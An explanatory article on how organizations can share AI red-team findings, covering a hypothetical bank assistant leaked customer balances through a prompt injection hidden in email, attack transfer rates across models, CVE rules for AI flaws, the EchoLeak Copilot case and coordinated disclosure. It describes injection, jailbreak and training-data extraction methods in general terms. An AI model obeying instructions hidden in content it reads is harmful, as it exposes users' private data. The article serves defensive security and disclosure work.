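# Sharing AI red-team findings between organizations without exposing clients or helping attackers

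## What a red-team finding contains and why other organizations need it

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the war games of the Prussian army, where red pieces stood for the enemy. American security agencies began red teaming computer systems in the 1980s, and AI companies followed after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Developers now attack their own models before release, companies that build products on those models hire outside testers, and independent researchers look for failures for prize money or out of interest.

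A red-team finding is the record of one successful attack. Much of its value is to other organizations, because many products run on the same few models and models from competing companies often fail in the same way. But the record can also serve as instructions for repeating the attack, and it may describe a client's confidential system. In practice, organizations don't share most of their findings. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI failures and concluded that the groups receiving reports rarely pass them on to others affected.

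### A finding at an invented bank

Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant that reads emails from customers, looks up accounts and sends replies. The bank rents the underlying model from a developer and hires a security firm to test the assistant. A tester emails an ordinary-looking enquiry that contains hidden instructions for the assistant. The assistant follows them and replies with the names and balances of other customers. The testers send the same email fifty times and get customer data fourteen times.

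The bank tells the developer, which adjusts a filter on its servers. The email now works twice in fifty tries. The bank then limits the assistant to the records of whichever customer wrote in, so it can't leak anyone else's data.

The bank and its numbers are made up to illustrate a real mechanism. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions for an AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as answer) to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

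This kind of attack is called a prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system then follows them against its user's interest. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes prompts that get past the model's safeguards, for instance to get help with a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Prompt injections and jailbreaks both exploit flaws, which are conditions or behaviors that let an AI system break a safety, security or use policy, whether or not anyone is attacking it. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

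The bank's trouble had two causes. The model followed instructions in text that it should have treated as data, and the bank had given the assistant access to every customer's records. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish testing a model from testing the whole system around it, and criticize most AI red teaming for testing only the model. The distinction affects who needs the finding, since the first weakness may affect every customer of the model's developer, while the second affects only companies that have set up an assistant in a similar way.

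### Seven parts that can travel separately

A red-team finding has at least seven parts, which differ in how risky and how useful they are to share, but people tend to discuss sharing it as if it were a single object.

| Part | In the bank's case | Use to an attacker | Exposure of the client | Use to another defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General technique | Text hidden in a customer's email can steer the assistant | Some | None by itself | High |
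| Exact prompts | The wording of the hidden passage | High | Low, unless it names the bank's tools | High, for retesting |
| Harmful output | The reply with other people's balances | High | High | Low |
| Model and version | Which model, which release, reached how | Some | Some | High, for users of the same model |
| Client's system and data | The mailbox, the lookup tool, the customer records | High, against this bank | High | Some |
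| Measured success rate | 14 in 50, then 2 in 50 | Some | Low | High, for setting priorities |
| Fix | The developer's filter, the bank's limit on records | Some, where others lack it | Low | High |

It is hard to decide whether to share the exact prompts, because an attacker can paste them in unchanged but a defender needs them too. A company that knows only the general technique must write its own prompts before it can test its product, and if they are weaker than the originals, the product may seem safe when it isn't. It is easier to decide whether to share the harmful output. If one bank's product leaks customers' balances, another bank can learn as much from a sentence describing the leak as from the balances themselves, and circulating them would repeat the breach. Weapon instructions produced by a jailbreak are dangerous even if the prompt stays secret.

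A supplier can do little with a finding that doesn't identify the model and version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the access channel (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

A report can reveal who the client is without naming it. Suppose forty banks in a country run an AI assistant, ten of them use the same model, and two of those ten let the assistant read incoming mail. A report that mentions the country, the model and the mail access narrows the client to two banks, and the date of the test may show which one. None of those details is secret by itself, because companies announce their AI products and developers often advertise their customers. Whoever edits a finding for release therefore has to judge the details together, along with what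 outsiders can already look up.

### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

Software companies have shared vulnerabilities for decades, using public numbered lists (CVE records) and agreed periods of silence. This practice assumes that anyone can reproduce a bug on a stated version and that the supplier can remove it by changing the code. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) argued that flaws in machine-learning models fit these assumptions poorly.

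An attack on a model works only some of the time, so the success rate belongs in the finding. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 models, in which one model failed on about 0.05% of injections typed straight into the chat and 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. Even a 3.77% rate is a concern, because sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing. Because results vary between attempts, a single success, or a single failure to reproduce one, is weak evidence. Cattell and Ghosh use the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to make some errors, so a report that it missed one message is nearly worthless, but a report of an easy method for getting past it is worth having.

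Complete fixes are also rare. Retraining the model or putting filters around it usually lowers the attack success rate without bringing it to zero. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker that had been trained on the same forty coding scenarios used in the test and made 200 attempts at each. Without extra protection, 57% of attempts succeeded. With probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions, the figure fell to 13%, but the attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. These conditions heavily favor the attacker, and defenses look much better in other settings. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios, although OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. A low success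 rate against known attacks doesn't guarantee a low rate against new ones, so a finding that describes a problem as fixed should include the success rate after the fix and the attacks used to measure it.

Most customers reach a model over the internet, and the developer changes it on its own servers. Cattell and Ghosh point out that users often cannot see which version they are using, and that after a repair nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem. In the coding test of Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic's safety filters sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that older model. A tester who reported the flaw under the product's name, Fable 5.1, would have attributed it to the wrong model.

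The last difference, and the most important for sharing, is that competitors' models may have the same flaw. A coding error usually affects only the program that contains it and any programs that copy its code. Cattell and Ghosh argued that some failures come from the design of a type of model and appear in all models of that type. Their argument was based largely on older systems such as spam filters and malware detectors, but there are now measurements for AI agents.

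### How often attacks carry over

Researchers say an attack transfers when it also works on a model or product other than the one where it was found. The largest measurements of transfer come from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and several large developers.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in spring 2025, in 44 simulated workplaces with made-up tools and data. The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and produced over 62,000 policy violations. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, and instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. For leaks of confidential information, the bank's problem, the rates were 7.8% and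 29.8%. Attacks that beat the stronger models tended to beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, Zou put the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15 to 50%.

A later competition dealt only with hidden instructions and set a stricter test. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants, across 13 models and 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

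The organizers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The exact percentages deserve little weight because 44 attacks is a small sample, but the pattern matches the 2025 results. The reruns also confirmed that the attacks are erratic, since many failed on the model they had originally broken.

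Some of the attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One template, which presented the agent's task as a simulation, worked with only small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant wrote all 63 versions of it. The template was therefore a problem for several companies at once, and none of them would necessarily have heard about it from the others.

Other tests found much less transfer. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that authorize payments, replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models at its middle difficulty levels, and no attack obtained an unauthorized payment from more than five models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attack strings automatically optimized against one model. These kept a fair amount of their effectiveness on a larger model of the same family, but succeeded less than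 2% of the time on the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Most of the payment attacks failed on every model, so they had no success to transfer. Of the 83 that worked on at least one model, 40 worked on two or more. The machine-made strings were tuned to the quirks of one small model, while the human attackers in the competitions wrote text that exploits how models in general follow instructions. Transfer therefore seems common among attacks that people devise against strong models, and uncommon among attacks that succeed on a weak model or by a narrow trick. This gives defenders with limited time a rough order of priority.

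The models in these competitions are now old, and newer ones are harder to break, but attacks still transfer between models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its 2026 competitions and ran them on models that those competitions had not targeted, so every success was a transfer. Anthropic reported the results in September 2026. Given fifteen attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Gray Swan chose attacks that were known to transfer well, so these figures are a reasonable guide to the danger of a finding that transfers well but overstate the danger of an average one.

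All these rates come from conditions that were easier for attackers than real life. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organizers asked suppliers to switch off their additional filters, and participants could see the agent's whole conversation. The bank's attacker would have had to guess most of that conversation.

### Who gains and who loses by sharing

The developer, which trains the model and usually runs it, has the most to gain from other people's findings and will pay for them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for an autumn contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Developers have less reason to share their own findings, because publishing their failures invites bad press and unflattering comparisons, and may show rivals and attackers how their safeguards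 work.

A deployer, which builds a product on someone else's model, can use a warning to change that product where the developer's repair falls short, as the bank did when it cut the assistant's access to records. The client is whoever pays for the test, which here is also the bank but can be a developer. The client is in the most awkward position because it bears nearly all of the exposure from sharing, while the benefit goes to other companies, some of them competitors. It therefore gains overall only if those companies share their own findings in return.

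Hired testers may see the same flaw at one client after another, so they are well placed to notice that it is general. Their contracts usually stop them from saying so, and a firm known for disclosing its clients' flaws would soon lose business. Independent researchers have more freedom and want credit, payment or just a fix, but reporting a flaw involves work and uncertainty. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers and asked where to report them; often they had to fill out a separate form for each company. Rediscovering such flaws is also getting harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack frontier models as the work has become more technical.

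Governments can compare findings across companies, which no single developer can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the later competition, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the center will use the attack data to improve its own security tests. But a government collection of working attacks would be worth stealing, and companies may hesitate to give evidence of their failures to a body close to their regulators.

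The competition's organizers dealt with these interests by dividing up the material. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attack data for its own models and gave the British and American institutes the full set. The public got the test environment, general descriptions of the most versatile templates, and 95 working attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. This division is sensible but leaves one gap. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were the most likely to work on other models, yet they went to Anthropic and two governments and not to the other companies whose models they also broke.

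## The CVE Program and flaws in AI products

Software companies already share information about flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which began in 1999. The list gives each publicly known vulnerability a number that suppliers, customers and security tools around the world use to refer to it. The nonprofit research organization MITRE runs the list, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds it. Flaws in AI products have started to appear there, including a prompt injection much like the one at the invented bank. Jailbreaks are mostly absent, and people disagree about whether they belong on the list.

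### From report to published record

More than 530 organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are suppliers that number flaws in their own products, and others are open-source foundations, bug bounty firms, research groups and national response teams. Each may act only within the scope it has published. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, set out the procedure.

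Someone who finds a flaw starts by contacting the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope fits best, usually the supplier. That CNA decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, and if someone has made it public or expects to, the CNA should assign a CVE number. It can reserve the number early and fill in the record later. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, often reserves a number as soon as it has confirmed an issue and started on a fix. It gives the number to the finder and keeps the entry non-public in the meantime.

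The supplier then works on a fix. The rules let the supplier and the finder decide how long any embargo lasts. A CNA should assign a number even if no fix exists. Once the CNA discloses the flaw, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, the CNA must reject the number. The list therefore has no confidential tier, so a company that wants to warn a few others privately has to do it another way.

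If a supplier refuses to assign a CVE number to a flaw that is already public, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the program, called a root, must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the root must direct another CNA to assign the number. A finder who hasn't published the flaw has to go through a dispute procedure if the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability.

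The August revision added a rule that matters to testers bound by confidentiality terms. A CNA must now offer at least one way to request a CVE number without accepting terms that restrict publication of the record. If it doesn't, it loses its right to decide first whether to assign a number, and the finder can go to another CNA.

### Why a number helps without the exploit

A CVE record can be very short. It must identify at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the vulnerability (or list it as unknown for now), describe the flaw in English and link to a public source. That source can be the supplier's own brief advisory. The record doesn't need to include working exploit code, a success rate or even a severity score.

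A CVE number is useful even without details of the attack. A bank can use it to ask a supplier whether a flaw is fixed in the service it rents, without either side sending the attack to the other. The number also lets two researchers find out that they have described the same flaw in different words. Keller writes in *No CVE, no problem* that when AI flaws have no numbers, findings scatter across blogs and advisories, suppliers use different labels for the same issue, and security teams cannot reliably remove duplicates. Keller works for Zafran, which sells security software, but the complaint matches what Longpre and colleagues heard from researchers who had to report one flaw to several companies separately.

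A CVE number doesn't indicate how urgent a flaw is. At a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable listed what else customers need to know, including whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they could reach it in the customers' own systems.

A CVE record names a product and its supplier but none of the customers, so it protects a client whose tester found the flaw in a product that many companies buy. It doesn't protect a client that built the faulty system itself, because the product's name identifies the client. The invented bank would have this problem if the record described its assistant's access to customer accounts. The CVE rules advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so flaws in many private systems will go unlisted anyway, and other companies will lose the chance to learn from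 them.

### EchoLeak, an agent flaw with a number

In January 2025 researchers at the startup Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's mail and documents, leak confidential data. The email contained hidden instructions. When Copilot later read them, it gathered private information and sent it to the attacker, without the user having to click on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft.

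Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, discovered further problems around it in May, and finished the repair before Aim published its research on June 11, according to Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a report. It took that long partly because the flaw was so new that finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining it to them took time. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected or needed to act. It published an entry anyway, purely for transparency, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

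The entry is CVE-2025-32711. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) has a full copy, which can be compared with the seven parts of a red-team finding.

| Part of the finding | What the EchoLeak record contains |
|---|---|
| General technique | The phrase "Ai command injection" and a broad category for injection flaws |
| Exact prompts | Nothing |
| Harmful output | Only that information could leak over a network |
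| Model and version | The product's name; a dash in place of the version; no underlying model |
| Client's system and data | Nothing |
| Measured success rate | Nothing |
| Fix | A link to Microsoft's advisory |

The CVE record describes the Copilot flaw in one sentence of sixteen words. A tag marks Copilot as available only as a hosted service, so customers cannot choose a version and the record does not list one. In an assessment, CISA added that nobody was known to have exploited the flaw and that an attacker could automate an attack.

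The record also carries two severity scores on a common scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own analysis to CVE records, gave it 7.5 (high). Both treated the loss of confidentiality as serious and the attack as easy. The scores differed because Microsoft judged that the harm could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could also tamper with some data, while the NVD accepted neither point. Since specialists can disagree this much about an ordinary data leak, small differences between scores should carry little weight with customers.

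Parts of the record could mislead readers. Its dates run from April 9, when Microsoft reserved the number, to June 11, when it published the entry, so measuring Microsoft's response by them would give nine weeks instead of five months. In November 2026, an automated forecast attached to GCVE's copy still gave EchoLeak a 7% chance of exploitation, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability seventeen months earlier. Such tools are designed on the assumption that customers patch software at their own pace.

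The CVE record is brief, but it links to Aim's research, which made the method public. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* used that research to summarize which of Microsoft's protections the attack had bypassed. The attack no longer worked on Copilot by then, because Aim had held back until the repair was complete. Aim hoped that other suppliers with similar flaws would, in Gruss's words, "wake up". Gruss thought other companies' agents might also be vulnerable, and Aim was offering interim protections to clients that used them. Unlike Aim's paying clients, a company that relied on the CVE list alone would have had no reason to check its own agent, because the record mentions only Copilot.

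### Which AI flaws should have numbers

Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE number although the flaw existed only on Microsoft's servers. In October 2025 it published a CVE record for another flaw in a hosted service under the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", so the number is the easiest way to tell the two records apart.

Under its policy of November 20, 2025, OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software that it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve, but generally doesn't reserve them for problems on its servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. It also covers only flaws found outside the company's standard internal security processes, so findings from OpenAI's internal security testing wouldn't reach the public CVE list through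 this policy.

In ShadowLeak, a flaw similar to EchoLeak, hidden instructions in an email could lead ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send data from a connected inbox to an attacker, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The data left from OpenAI's systems, so the customer's own monitoring could miss the theft. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. Under the policy it adopted in November, a flaw like this would generally not get a CVE number.

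A reasonable argument for OpenAI's position is that customers have nothing to install once a supplier has repaired its servers, so a record may only add to the volume of CVE records. But the CVE rules recommend a record when people other than the supplier need to act *or* assess a risk, and a company whose inboxes were exposed for weeks has a risk to assess. The rules also forbid CNAs from deciding whether to assign a record based only on the type of technology, and they give cloud services and AI as examples. OpenAI's "generally" leaves room for exceptions, so its policy doesn't plainly break that rule, but the two are hard to reconcile.

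NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a broader argument that covers models wherever they run. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes a stranger's text to its database as a command, the database will run it, and the fault lies with the website. NVIDIA argues that a model that responds to a hostile prompt is likewise working as designed, and that the application around it should have limited access or caught the prompt. The article applies this reasoning to stolen models, leaked training data and jailbreaks. When malicious code runs while a program loads a model, the article blames the loading software. NVIDIA's own software for running models has CVE records, so the company isn't simply shifting blame to others.

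NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have a CVE record. The first is whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case.

The questions work well for EchoLeak. The model inside Copilot acted on text that it had been given, as language models do, and the weakness was not unique to that model. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* calls it a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The model therefore gets no record. Copilot does, because Microsoft had combined mailbox access, filters and outgoing connections in a way that let data escape, and could change that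 combination. The actual CVE record is also for Copilot. However, Gruss traced EchoLeak to the way agents process trusted and untrusted text together, and thought that the lasting repair might have to come in the models. If that is right, a record for one application leaves out part of the cause.

A universal jailbreak is harder to classify. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, so a model that helps with a weapon has failed to work as intended. Whether it has also violated a security property depends on how one reads the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Part of the definition concerns harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a jailbreak may harm none of these, since no data leaks and the service keeps running. But the definition also covers behaviors that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer's ban on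 weapons help could count as one. NVIDIA relies on the narrower part, about confidentiality, integrity and availability.

It would be pointless to give a CVE number to the general weakness that models can be jailbroken. Numbering a particular jailbreak that works on a stated release at a measured rate makes more sense, because the developer can retest it and reduce its success rate. The most dangerous jailbreaks are probably those that work on several companies' models. Under NVIDIA's question about uniqueness, that breadth is a reason not to number them, but it is the best reason to number them if the purpose is to warn other organizations.

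The CVE rules provide for flaws that affect many products, but awkwardly. Products that share faulty code get one number between them, while products that don't share code should get one each. Competing models would normally fall under the second rule, so a jailbreak that worked on four developers' models would have four records, which the CNAs could link but wouldn't have to. If there is no secure way to use a function, every product that relies on it comes under a single number. That rule could be read to cover prompt injection, but one number for all prompt injection would be as useless as NVIDIA fears.

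### Where the program is drawing the line

The program set up a working group on AI in August 2024. Keller reports that the group concluded early on that a prompt injection should generally not get a CVE number if it only gets past a detector, but can get one if it causes a familiar kind of security failure, such as exposing personal data. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which approves the program's rules, record the group's view that most issues arise in applications and not in the models. Board members wanted more precise guidance and were still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

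The August 2026 rules similarly advise CNAs not to count the bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or wrongly implemented. Most filters against jailbreaks are imperfect detectors, so this will exclude most jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak might still qualify if it showed that the whole safeguard was ineffective. Under the rules, CNAs should also assign a number if they are still unsure whether a flaw qualifies after a serious effort to decide. They should also accept a supplier's own judgment that a vulnerability exists, so a developer that wanted to number its jailbreaks could probably do so already.

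The case for assigning CVE identifiers to model flaws is strongest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. These files have fixed versions, like ordinary software, and the developer cannot repair the copies on other people's machines. Each user has to add a filter, move to a newer release or live with the risk, and needs to know about the flaw to make that choice. This is much closer to the situation the CVE list was made for than is a chatbot running on its developer's servers.

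Even so, nobody could use a list with an entry for each of the more than 62,000 policy violations that participants produced in the 2025 agent competition. For ordinary software, the rules limit the count by giving separate numbers only to flaws that a supplier can fix independently. But with a model, it is hard to predict which prompts retraining will stop. CNAs would have to number techniques instead of prompts and accept blurred boundaries between techniques.

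It is easier to justify CVE numbers for poisoned models, and even NVIDIA accepts that they may deserve them. An attacker who corrupts a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The damage is in one set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which users can identify and delete. The CVE rules also let CNAs assign numbers to products that someone has modified to be malicious. NVIDIA would still rather handle most such cases by checking where data and model files came from.

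### AI flaws already on the list

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop in October 2025, Maugeri (2025) tried to count how many existing CVE records concern AI. The study covered about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents in which one proposed a category for each record and another criticized the choice. The categories were flaws unrelated to AI, conventional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on, and adversarial flaws, which involve attacks on the AI itself. The system then sorted the adversarial flaws using a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

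About 1.57% of the records (some 2,000) concerned AI. Two-thirds of these described conventional flaws in supporting software. Only 0.52% of all records, fewer than 700, were adversarial, and suppliers had disclosed these mainly since 2024. Some categories in the taxonomy had little coverage.

These figures are approximate. If the system had wrongly labeled one ordinary record in 200 as adversarial, it would have added about 630 false cases, nearly as many as it found. It probably also missed some adversarial cases, because a record as short as EchoLeak's gives a classifier little information. Maugeri recommends using the full advisories in future. The low share is also poor evidence that attacks on AI are rare, since it depends on which flaws CNAs choose to assign CVE numbers.

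More recent records show that prompt-based attacks get CVE numbers when they affect software that people install. The CVE program's companion list of weakness types now has a category for programs that fail to neutralize text before it reaches a language model. One 2026 record in that category covers an Amazon toolkit for building agents, in which a crafted prompt could bypass human approval for running code. The record lists the affected versions and the release users should install, which was unnecessary in EchoLeak's record.

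### More records than analysts can handle

Assigning CVE numbers to more AI flaws would add work to a system that is already overloaded. The CVE list gained 48,171 records in 2025. By mid-April 2026 it had gained another 18,247, 27.9% more than in the same period a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Forecasts for all of 2026 ranged from 50,000 to about 70,000.

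Those forecasts were made before AI models had their full effect on the number of CVE records. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI found that June had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity records as any month before the announcement. By May 22 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to a security mailing list post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

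In April, NIST stopped trying to analyze every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products, which help customers match flaws to their own systems. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* reports that they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. They now prioritize flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. The NVD lists the rest as "Not Scheduled", though anyone can request an analysis by email.

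The named categories of critical software don't include AI assistants or models. NIST will therefore usually not analyze a prompt injection in a product that no federal agency uses until attackers exploit it. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a CNA has supplied one. Under this policy, EchoLeak's record might have shown only Microsoft's score of 9.3. That score was higher than NIST's, but customers have lost a check on suppliers that score their own flaws too low.

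People in the program disagree about how serious the overload is. At the July forum, the analyst Jerry Gamblin argued that the list is growing mostly because detection has improved, and that only a small share of records ever need urgent action. Other participants described report volumes at least ten times the earlier level, with many duplicates and many polished reports that turned out to be wrong. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Katie Noble, a CVE Board member who works at Intel, told an audience in August that she doubted the program could keep up. Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official, said it would "find a way to scale".

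The program has responded in part by giving OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CNAs for research. This lets the two companies assign CVE IDs to bugs that their models find in other suppliers' software, but it creates no new route for assigning one to a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires AI companies to supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding, and propose a fix where feasible. They may not assign a CVE number to a flaw if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, they must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA, and if no CNA has published a record after 72 hours, the AI company may assign the number and publish. That is little time for a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings. The terms also require the companies to notify suppliers before any public disclosure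 and to avoid exposing unrepaired flaws where they can, but don't guarantee a minimum time for repairs.

The pilot will run for an initial six months before the CVE Program reviews it. In the meantime, OpenAI may be able to publish a CVE record for a bug in a volunteer's software three days after writing to its author, while OpenAI's own policy keeps jailbreaks of the model that found the bug off the CVE list. The difference is partly justified, because the software's users may need to install a new version and ChatGPT's users don't. But other developers whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak can't learn about it from the list.

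## Coordinated disclosure with an embargo

The CVE list alerts everyone at once, so a finder who wants several developers to repair a jailbreak before attackers hear of it has to tell those developers privately first. Software security has a long-standing practice for this, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw to the suppliers whose products have it, and they agree on a publication date. Until that date, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo. Some jailbreak bounties, by contrast, require finders to stay silent indefinitely.

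### How a report moves through CERT/CC

Coordinated disclosure often involves only the finder and one supplier, as it did when Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft. A flaw that affects several suppliers is harder to handle because the finder may not know all of them, and the first supplier to publish a fix may reveal the flaw before the others have finished theirs.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University acts as a neutral party in such cases, following a procedure described in its guide for finders and suppliers. A finder submits a report and asks for help. CERT/CC checks the report and may decline it, for instance because the flaw is minor or staff are short. If it accepts, it contacts the supplier and plans a publication date, typically 45 days after its first attempt at contact. It then helps the supplier develop and test a fix, and helps notify downstream companies,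 whose own products contain the faulty one. These companies get the fix privately before publication if possible. If the supplier never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream companies itself and then publishes anyway.

One or two weeks before the embargo ends, CERT/CC sends the supplier and the finder a draft of its advisory, called a Vulnerability Note, for comment. All three can publish on the day the embargo ends. CERT/CC decides what appears on its site, but the finder still owns the information and may release it at any time, so the embargo depends more on trust than on a contract.

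Many people can learn of a flaw before the public does. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* extends early notice to anyone who can contribute to a solution and has a trusted relationship with the center. This group often includes outside experts, the center's sponsors, critical infrastructure sites at risk, and suppliers whose products turn out not to have the flaw. For a jailbreak that might work on every large model, following this policy would mean telling most of the industry.

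A coordinator can also protect a client by keeping the finder anonymous. CERT/CC gives suppliers the finder's name unless the finder objects, and its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists relaying a report anonymously among a coordinator's possible roles. The guide describes this role for finders who fear lawsuits, but the invented bank's testers could use it too. Other developers would then receive the hidden passage and its success rate without learning which security firm sent them, so they couldn't look up that firm's customers. The developer of the bank's own model might still find the test in its logs.

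### How long suppliers get

CERT/CC adopted its 45-day limit in the autumn of 2000. *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported that the center would publish whether or not the supplier had a fix ready. In its policy, CERT/CC still defends this practice by arguing that finders who see no responsible way to publish often release flaws themselves to force suppliers to act. It also calls 45 days a tough deadline for a large organization. Evidence that attackers are using a flaw will probably shorten the period, and a fix that requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system will lengthen it.

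Other limits range from two weeks to three months. The security mailing lists for open-source software allow at most 14 days. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, gives suppliers 60 days, with a possible 30 more in special circumstances. Many researchers use 90 days.

A developer can add a filter on its own servers within these limits, often in days, but retraining a model can take months and is probably one of the difficult repairs for which CERT/CC allows more time. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, longer than any of these limits, even though the flaw was only in its own product and it controlled every copy.

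### Training data from ChatGPT, 2023

An early AI case closely followed the software disclosure model. In July 2023 a team of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it reproduce text from its training data. After a while it stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied word for word from web pages.

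In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) checked whether ChatGPT's output matched text that was already online. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they assembled nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for matches. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row (a token is a word or part of one) matched exactly. For about $200 in fees they recovered more than ten thousand examples, and they estimated that further queries could extract over ten times as much. The attack made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as it did in normal use. Earlier methods had extracted almost nothing, so training the model to behave as a chat assistant had seemed to prevent such leaks.

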